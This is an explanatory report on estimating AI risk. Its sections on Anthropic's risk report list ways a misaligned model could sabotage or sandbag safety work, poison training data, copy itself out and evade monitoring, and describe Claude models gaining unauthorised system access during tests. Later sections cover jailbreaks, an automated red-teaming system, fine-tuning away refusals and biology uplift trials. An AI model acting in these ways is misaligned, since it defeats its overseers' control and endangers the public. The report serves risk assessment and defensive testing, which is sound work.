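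On the logarithmic scale, a 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms, so five cautious values put the total 5 × 1.645 = 8.22 single-input standard deviations above its median. Because independent errors partly cancel out, the standard deviation of the sum is only √5, or 2.24, times that of a single input. The all-cautious total is therefore 8.22 / 2.24 = 3.68 of the sum's own standard deviations above the median, and the true figure would exceed it only about once in 8,500 cases. The actual 95th percentile of the total is about 470 deaths a year.

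Multiplying medians has the opposite problem, because the result is lower than the average. A lognormal quantity has a long upper tail, which pulls its average above its median, and the gap grows as more inputs are multiplied together. With these five inputs, the average is about 120 deaths a year, three times the 40 in the table. The original calculation is fine if its inputs are averages, so planners need to say whether a "central" value is an average or a median.

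This assumes the errors are independent, and some of them probably aren't. If planners have underestimated the model, they may be wrong about both the added chance of success and the number of groups the model attracts. If all five errors always rose and fell together, 9,720 would be the 95th percentile. The true 95th percentile is probably somewhere between that and the figure for independent errors.

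Planners should therefore state which inputs are worst-case. Someone who sees only the figure of 9,720 can't tell whether it describes a one-in-20 possibility or a one-in-8,500 one. The difference may not matter in a drill meant to strain the response team, but it matters a lot when a company is dividing its budget. If the biology team uses 95th percentiles and the team working on rogue agents uses medians, biology will look much worse even if the two risks are equal. Managers may also add their own safety margin, not knowing that the analysts have already added five.

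### Anthropic's case on misalignment

When planners estimate misuse risk, they can look at how often people have tried something similar. There is no such record for an AI model causing a catastrophe on its own, and the danger depends partly on what the model would do in situations nobody has tested. Anthropic still tried to break this risk into parts in its August 2026 risk report. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July, and the two that matter most are Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company doesn't plan to release Model 2.

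In the threat model, an AI system with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with its systems or decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

- holding back effort across safety research in general
- deliberately undermining particular safety research
- planting hidden flaws in code to help future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models
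- copying itself out of the company and operating independently
- running undetected inside the company without authorisation
- undermining research at other large AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Honest mistakes don't count, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, also excluded them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that most of what went wrong when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face was incidental harm by models pursuing something else. thezvi also argues that corrupting a training process can be just as damaging when nobody intends it.

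Anthropic divides the total risk into harm through the eight pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that someone deliberately engineered. It then divides the first category by the kind of misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would affect the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, so that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

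| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Anthropic's view of its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence (Claim 4) | Likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5) |

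Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which means that harm through unlisted pathways is also low. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Claim 1, which supports most of the others, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Much of the evidence for the later claims is that Anthropic looked for signs of a problem and didn't find them. For example, it argues that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely partly because earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no sign of it. That is good evidence only if the models couldn't have hidden the signs. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, so the argument has fewer than eight independent supports, even though it lists eight claims.

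Part of the argument for Claim 4 resembles the misuse example. To cause a catastrophe, a model would have to get many things right in a row, and Anthropic thinks current models aren't capable enough. But part of the argument for Claim 5 requires four things to go right for Anthropic: a misaligned model would probably try more than once, many of those attempts would happen where the company is monitoring, staff would detect at least one, and they would then limit the harm. If each of these were 90% likely given the ones before it, all four would hold only 66% of the time.

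There was already some reason to doubt the detection step. On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. thezvi points out that Anthropic had not noticed them until events at OpenAI prompted it to check, and asks how sure the company can be that it would notice something worse.

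### Why the rating rose to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but that the recent incident disclosures had made it less certain. The attack on Hugging Face had also made Anthropic less confident in one of its arguments for Claim 3, that misalignment on this scale wouldn't arise unless someone trained a model to have it. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of another incident, in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

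So Anthropic raised the rating mainly because it was less sure of its reasoning, which is a sound reason. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when an argument gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is flawed can matter more than the probability it gives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chain of claims puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the chain is badly wrong and the risk is really 1 in 20. The overall risk is then about 6 in 10,000. Finding out whether the chain is sound could change that figure much more than refining the individual steps would.

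A simpler problem with "very low" is that the parts of the risk add up, so the total can't be smaller than its largest part. thezvi observes that Claim 8 rates engineered misalignment as "low", so the total must be at least "low" even if everything else is negligible. thezvi would have chosen "low" anyway because of uncertainty about the whole model, but rejects Claim 7 for much the same reason that Collman and colleagues distrust lists of imagined disasters.

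### What outside reviewers could check

In October, three outside researchers from METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

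Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but didn't change any of their conclusions during the publication process. The lack of access seems a more serious limit than the veto. Reviewers who read only a company's report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but they can't do much to find out whether that evidence is complete.

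In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside group, Anthropic staff found a set that the company's original search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The wider search found no other cases as serious.

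METR has done other reviews on different terms. In March, the reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, saw an unredacted report and some additional materials. They agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That review covered a different threat, so it doesn't confirm the October one, but it shows that reviewers can agree with a company's overall rating and still dispute a finding that would affect what the company has to do next.

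### Models with published numbers

Campos and colleagues propose putting numbers into the chain with a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts might say, for example, which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then make up a test whose score is tied to an estimate of real-world risk.

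SaferAI, the organisation behind that proposal, later applied this approach to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of different attacks and divided each into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. They estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts in a Delphi study and language models acting as experts linked these quantities to scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The researchers then combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from the range for each input and records the outcome.

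They found that AI helped attackers in all three of the ways they highlight, making attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets. The source of the help differed by type of attack, which is useful for deciding where to put defences. The simulation also avoids multiplying five worst cases together, because it rarely draws an extreme value for every input at once, but it can't correct bad inputs. The simulated experts are cheap to consult, but models with similar training may well share the same mistakes, and agreement among them could make an estimate look more certain than it is.

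For biology, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory.

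These figures are expert opinions about an event with very little history, and some of the experts' other forecasts quickly proved wrong. Most of them expected AI to reach that level on the test only after 2030, but testing suggested that a model had already done so by the time the study came out. This is a reason to distrust their timing, but it gives little reason to reject their view that safeguards could remove most of the added risk, because that estimate doesn't depend on when AI gains the ability.

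### False precision and visible assumptions

Critics reasonably object that an estimate of 58 deaths a year looks like a measurement, even though changing one guess could double or halve it. A company could also adjust its inputs until the total falls below its own limit, and with five or six uncertain inputs it could do so without choosing any value that looks unreasonable. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. An exact probability for a step is therefore of little use if connecting a new tool changes the step.

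Using words instead of numbers doesn't remove the guesses. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office, described in a 1964 essay how his staff had agreed to report a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When he asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Anthropic's "low", "very low" and "somewhat likely" can cause the same confusion, since two people could both accept the "low" rating and disagree by a factor of a hundred about the danger. Nobody can multiply these ratings without first deciding what probabilities they stand for.

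In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which used event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a serious reactor accident. A review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. The study had already identified small leaks and human error, which the industry had neglected, as major contributors to risk. Its chains of steps were therefore useful for finding weaknesses, even though its overall probability estimates deserved little trust.

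AI developers can use their own estimates in much the same way. The invented example is a weak basis for claiming that a model will cause 40 deaths a year. It is a fairly good basis for testing whether the model helps with production before testing whether it helps with release, because that order stays the same even when the numbers change a lot. Where a decision does depend on the total, as the decision to release a model might, the developer should give a range and say which input would change the decision if it were wrong. If that input is the share of attempts that safeguards stop, a critic who thinks 90% is too optimistic can put in 50% and see that the added deaths rise from 40 to 200 a year.

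## Testing misuse scenarios by red-teaming and trials

Before releasing a model, a developer can test two of the inputs to a misuse estimate. The first is how much the model improves an attacker's chances at the hardest step, which testers measure by removing the safeguards and getting as much help from the model as they can. The second is how often the safeguards keep attackers from getting that help, which testers measure by trying to break them. Both tests are forms of red-teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary, and both can make the model look safer than it is if the testers don't try hard enough.

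### What makes a test worst-case

The easiest misuse test is to send a model dangerous requests and count how many it refuses. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have often relied on this. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker would retrain the model. Their own model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained away the refusals and improved its biology skills, it scored higher than their estimate for human experts.

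A worst-case test therefore assumes a capable adversary who keeps trying. Testers use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and they put serious effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do. They might give it tools, let it attempt the same problem many times, or train it further. When the test is of the safeguards, the developer can also share inside knowledge, because real attackers may have months to learn what testers have only days to learn. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government red-teamers direct access to the scores from its safety classifiers, which real attackers don't normally see.

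Even a strenuous test can miss some of a model's abilities. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, tools and supporting software may get more out of the same model later. If testers get a model to solve 40% of a set of tasks, someone else might get it to solve 60% next month. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't. For the same reason, OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it has. To interpret a low score, readers need to know how many hours, how much computing power and which tools the testers used.

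### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

The lower-bound rule matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't take the weights back if someone later finds a better way to use them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a released one.

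The researchers then trained the model as an adversary might, using the reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results its trainers want. The researchers first rewarded compliance with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging the model's general abilities. They then made a biology version, trained with a web browser and specialist data, and a hacking version, trained on 264 challenges from security competitions. They didn't test self-improvement because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that extra training was unlikely to change this.

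They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) to see what the release would add to the tools attackers could already download. They also compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both areas.

The extra training helped a lot in biology. The tuned model was generally the strongest open-weight model, though often by a small margin. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

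The hacking version barely improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses like poor time management. Neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

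These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The researchers thought it might add a little to the biological risk from open-weight models but wouldn't significantly advance what such models could do.

The researchers didn't give the rival models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them, which makes that conclusion more cautious. It is less cautious in other ways because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the hacking data contained no examples of real, previously unknown flaws. Despite the words "worst-case" in the title, the scores are still a lower bound by OpenAI's own rule. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open-weight releases could raise risk a little at a time, a "boiling frog" problem.

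The study's findings on hacking were soon out of date. In August 2025, every model the researchers had evaluated was meaningfully below "High" in cybersecurity. A year later, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners, who had access to its Claude Mythos models, found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. These are closed models, so the figures don't show what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, but they do show why a developer can't reuse a reassuring comparison from the year before. The method is still useful if the developer repeats it with current models and current ways of getting the most out of them.

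### Experts, planners and novices

Expert red-teamers mostly test safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many questions, because one person can find it and many others can use it.

In 2024, about 182 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifier Challenges*, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge that Anthropic opened in February 2025. In more than 300,000 chats by 339 people, four teams got through all eight levels, one of them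 with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had changed the system between the two tests so that it refused fewer harmless requests, which may have made it easier to jailbreak. Even so, the first test was a poor predictor of the second.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) reported that red-teamers had spent more than 1,700 hours on a newer system without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model. That is good evidence about universal jailbreaks, but an attack that worked fully on only five questions would not have counted, and five answers might be all that a particular attacker needed.

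None of this shows whether the answers would help anyone, so researchers measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with other available tools. In an early study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND had small teams play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, while others had only the internet. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Experts judged the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups. The study used models from 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. It also assessed only the plans, and attackers would still have to carry them out.

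More recent models substantially improve novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a virology troubleshooting test, their average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277.

The largest public trial of novices in a real laboratory found much less. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught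 them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the work into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22.

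Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The misuse calculation assumed that a model made production five times as likely, which is well above this range, but that figure was for a whole stage of an attack and the range is for one laboratory task.

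The completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6% do not prove that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was not a worst-case test either. Participants had four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A skilled user might have got much more out of the same models, and later models may be better at tasks these ones got wrong, such as choosing reagents. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It does measure, better than the other methods, how much ordinary beginners gained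 from mid-2025 models in hands-on work.

| | Expert red-teaming | Planning exercise | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | RAND, 2024 | Hong and colleagues |
| Participants | Skilled attackers | Small teams playing attackers | 153 novices |
| Effort | Over 1,700 hours in total | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
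| Result | No universal jailbreak | No significant difference between plans | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Link in the scenario | Whether safeguards deny help | Whether the attacker has a workable plan | Whether the attacker can do the practical work |
| Main gap | Whether the help would be useful | Whether anyone could carry out the plan | What skilled users or later models could do |

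A developer that combines these results has to account for which safeguards were on in each test. The laboratory trial measured help from models without classifiers, so it applies to the "unrestricted model" column of the misuse calculation. Expert red-teaming can then help estimate the share of attempts that safeguards stop. If a trial already had safeguards on, a developer that discounted its result for safeguards would count the same protection twice.

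Real cyberattacks offer a further check. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth that AI adds to an attack, using cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A test that only records whether an attack succeeds would miss the uplift if AI let an attacker do the same thing to ten times as many victims. Real cases have their own bias, though, because Anthropic can only describe the attackers it noticed.

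### Automated attackers

Testers are finding it harder to break the best safeguards in the time a test allows. A developer may have hours or days to check a model before release, while attackers have months afterwards. Anthropic had been relying partly on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks they report, but worried that it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than a bounty could simulate. It therefore set a goal of building a red-teaming method that would outdo the combined efforts of the bounty's hundreds of participants.

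In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Both used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, making 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission on 23 pairs and tied it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

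智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) summarises a fuller account that Anthropic published in November. The system, called Anvil, runs on Claude. In one of the human bounties, participants had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, plus weaker ones for three others. Without Anvil, Anthropic could easily have concluded from that result that its classifiers were working well.

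The comparison showed that human testers are still useful. Anthropic sorted the attacks into 54 general approaches. Humans and Anvil both found 30 of these, only humans found 18, and only Anvil found six. Anvil was usually better at carrying out the approaches both found, but a developer that relied on it alone would have missed a third of the 54.

Anvil also did better than outside experts against Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, 智东西 reports. It broke through in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking from half an hour to three and a half hours each. The experts tried 22 combinations and reported success in 11, but Anthropic rejected nine of those because the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. That rule is sensible for judging one model's safeguards, but a worst-case test should count the combination because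 a real attacker would be willing to use two models.

Claude's safeguards would make it harder for an outsider to build something like Anvil. When Anthropic switched them on for the Claude model doing the attacking, they blocked up to 97% of its sessions. Anvil also has tools for probing classifier scores, which outsiders would normally lack. An attacker could still use an open-weight model without safeguards. The main obstacle would then be that model's ability, since Anvil got better as the Claude model behind it improved, but this obstacle will probably shrink as open-weight models catch up.

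The results give planners reason to lower the share of determined attackers they expect classifiers to stop. The classifiers still made attacks take more effort. With cybersecurity safeguards on, Anvil had to send up to 28 times as many messages to complete a task, and each extra message gives the developer another chance to notice the attack, but only if someone is monitoring. In its May 2025 report on these safeguards, Anthropic listed monitoring after the fact, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks alongside the classifiers.

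### What a clean result allows

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. It is tempting to conclude that the safeguard works every time, but it could fail once in every hundred attempts and still have a small chance of passing this test. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail to get through is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate *p* is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* = 300 attempts is about 4.9%. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time, which here is almost exactly 1%. This limit is approximately 3/*n*, so 300 attempts without a failure give a limit of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%.

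If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, attackers who make 10,000 tries can expect about 100 successes. A single success may be all an attacker needs, so even a much better safeguard can pass the test and then fail in use. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, the 300-attempt test would record no failures 97% of the time, but attackers making 10,000 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

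The 1% limit assumes that the attempts are independent and that attackers will do the same kinds of things as the testers, and neither is likely. If ten testers each try 30 variations on an idea of their own, the 300 attempts may provide little more evidence than ten independent ones, because when an idea doesn't work, most of its variations won't either. Ten independent attempts without a failure only show that the failure rate is probably below 26%.

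Attackers also adapt by learning from each refusal, sharing what works and concentrating on the weakest point they find. A safeguard that fails in 1% of test attempts may fail in most attempts once someone finds a universal jailbreak, until the developer fixes the problem. The average failure rate from a test is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate a week after someone posts a working method online.

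Anthropic's work on classifiers that stop its models from leaking their hidden reasoning gives an idea of how much test results can differ from real use. As 智东西 reports, when Anthropic replayed a fixed set of old attacks against improved classifiers, only 0.4% got through. In real traffic to one model, Opus 5, attempts to extract the reasoning still succeeded 8.1% of the time, down from 18.6%, so the improvements did seem to help. The replay and real-traffic rates don't measure quite the same thing, but a planner who had used 0.4% as the failure rate would have underestimated the rate in real traffic by a factor of about 20.

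The calculation overstates the risk in one respect. It assumes an attacker can make all 10,000 attempts, when a real attacker might lose their account after the first few. A developer that wants to count account bans as a safeguard should test them by having red-teamers work under the same bans as everyone else and recording how far they get.

The number of attempts in a test report is therefore less informative than the number of different approaches, who tried them, and whether the testers could adapt as they went. A result such as "no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" can't be used in the formula, because nobody knows how many independent attempts an hour represents.

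### Checking that the safeguards are on

Red-teamers can only test the safeguards on the routes they use. Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models, according to The Next Web's report on the company's August risk report. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The classifiers had already been off there for about eight months when *Constitutional Classifiers++* came out with its clean result in January 2026.

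A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached anyone who could review them. Outside vendors were responsible for vetting the contractors, and many had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

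After discovering the gap, Anthropic used the model Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming and 62 did not. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

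That is probably right, but the review has weak points. By the same arithmetic as before, even with 30 clean transcripts, roughly a tenth of the 378 labelled "red-teaming" could be something worse. The label also offers little reassurance, since Anthropic says a red-teaming job is what would have given a malicious contractor access. And the staff could read only what Sonnet 5 had flagged.

A gap like this limits how much improving the classifiers can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that classifiers stop 90% of the attempts they screen, but 5% of all attempts come by a route where they are off. Then 14.5% of attempts get through, compared with 10% if classifiers covered every route. Improving the classifiers until they stop 99% lowers the share to about 6%, and no further improvement can bring it below 5%. If attackers learn about the open route and use it for half of their attempts,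 more than half of all attempts get through even with the better classifiers.

A developer can find gaps in a filter's coverage with routine, fairly inexpensive tests. It can list every route to its models, including those for contractors, staff and outside testers, and regularly send a harmless request that should trigger the filter through each one. Someone then checks that the filter blocked the request, that the system recorded it, and that the record reached a person who would act on it. If a route has a legitimate exemption, the developer should record on the list who approved it and when it ends. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, a similar problem inside the company.

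A list like this won't cover unintended access routes. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the flaw had been open for several weeks by then. A red-team exercise for this scenario would have to start with a contractor's login and test what else it gives access to, rather than look for a jailbreak.

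## Planning for a sudden jump in capability

A capability jump is a rise in a model's abilities that is larger or faster than the developer planned for. A red-team result from before the jump becomes misleading if the developer still relies on it afterward. A jump can come from a new model, new tools for an old model, or faster progress across the field, and each disrupts a different part of a plan.

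### Three kinds of jump

A developer usually expects to see its models approach a capability threshold, then build the safeguards, and only then train a model that crosses it. But if the last model was well below the threshold and the next is well above it, the developer has a dangerous model before it has the safeguards.

Better tools or prompts can also make an old model stronger. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out unfamiliar environments for themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Such a jump undermines approvals the developer has already given. Because the weights haven't changed, a rule that requires tests only for newly trained models wouldn't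 require a retest.

If AI does more of the work of AI research, progress could speed up. Everything the developer has scheduled by date, including tests, safeguards and outside reviews, would then fall behind at once. This can happen even if no single model is a surprising advance on its predecessor, because releases may come closer together.

### Safety margins and the timing of tests

The usual defence against a sudden jump is a safety margin, a gap between the point where developers apply safeguards and the point where they expect danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, combined a margin with two triggers for a full round of tests. Staff had to judge whether a model was far enough below each threshold that it was unlikely to reach it without surprising advances in widely available ways of improving a finished model. They had to repeat the full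 tests once a model was notably stronger than the last fully tested one, defined as having four times the effective compute, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic meant the growth trigger for new models and the six-month trigger for old models with new tools. It based the second trigger on calendar time because it had no good way to measure the improvements from those tools directly.

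Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines "double the rate of progress" as making as much progress in one year as the company would normally see in two, which helps show how a faster pace would affect a schedule like this. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, so effective scale grows 9 times. Growth compounds, so a year at double the rate would multiply effective scale by 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

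If effective scale grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows by a factor of *g*ᵗ over *t* years. The normal annual factor is 9, so effective scale normally grows by a factor of 3, the square root of 9, between tests six months apart. At double the pace, it grows by a factor of 9 between tests.

| Pace of progress | Growth in a year | Growth between six-month tests | Time to grow 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
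| Normal | 9 times | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Half as fast again | 27 times | 5.2 times | 5.0 months |
| Doubled | 81 times | 9 times | 3.8 months |

At the normal pace, a developer that tests every six months and leaves a fourfold margin stays within that margin. At double that pace, its models could grow by more than twice what the margin allows before the next test. A growth trigger would require a test after 3.8 months, which is the reason to space tests by growth as well as by date. At this faster pace, the developer would have to test every three months to limit growth between tests to threefold.

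The margin also has to cover the time it takes to build safeguards after a worrying result. If that takes three months and development continues, nine months could pass between the last clean test and the safeguards being ready. Effective scale would normally grow 5.2-fold in that time, or 27-fold at the doubled pace. Very few developers could leave a margin that wide, so most would need to build safeguards earlier or slow development while they build them.

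The middle row of the table may be the most important for planners. If the supply of chips holds growth in computing power to 3 times a year and AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year for effective scale to grow 81 times. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress. If AI doubled the pace of that work, algorithms would become 9 times as efficient in a year and effective scale would grow 27 times. That falls short of Anthropic's definition of doubled progress, but it is fast enough to exceed a fourfold margin between six-month tests.

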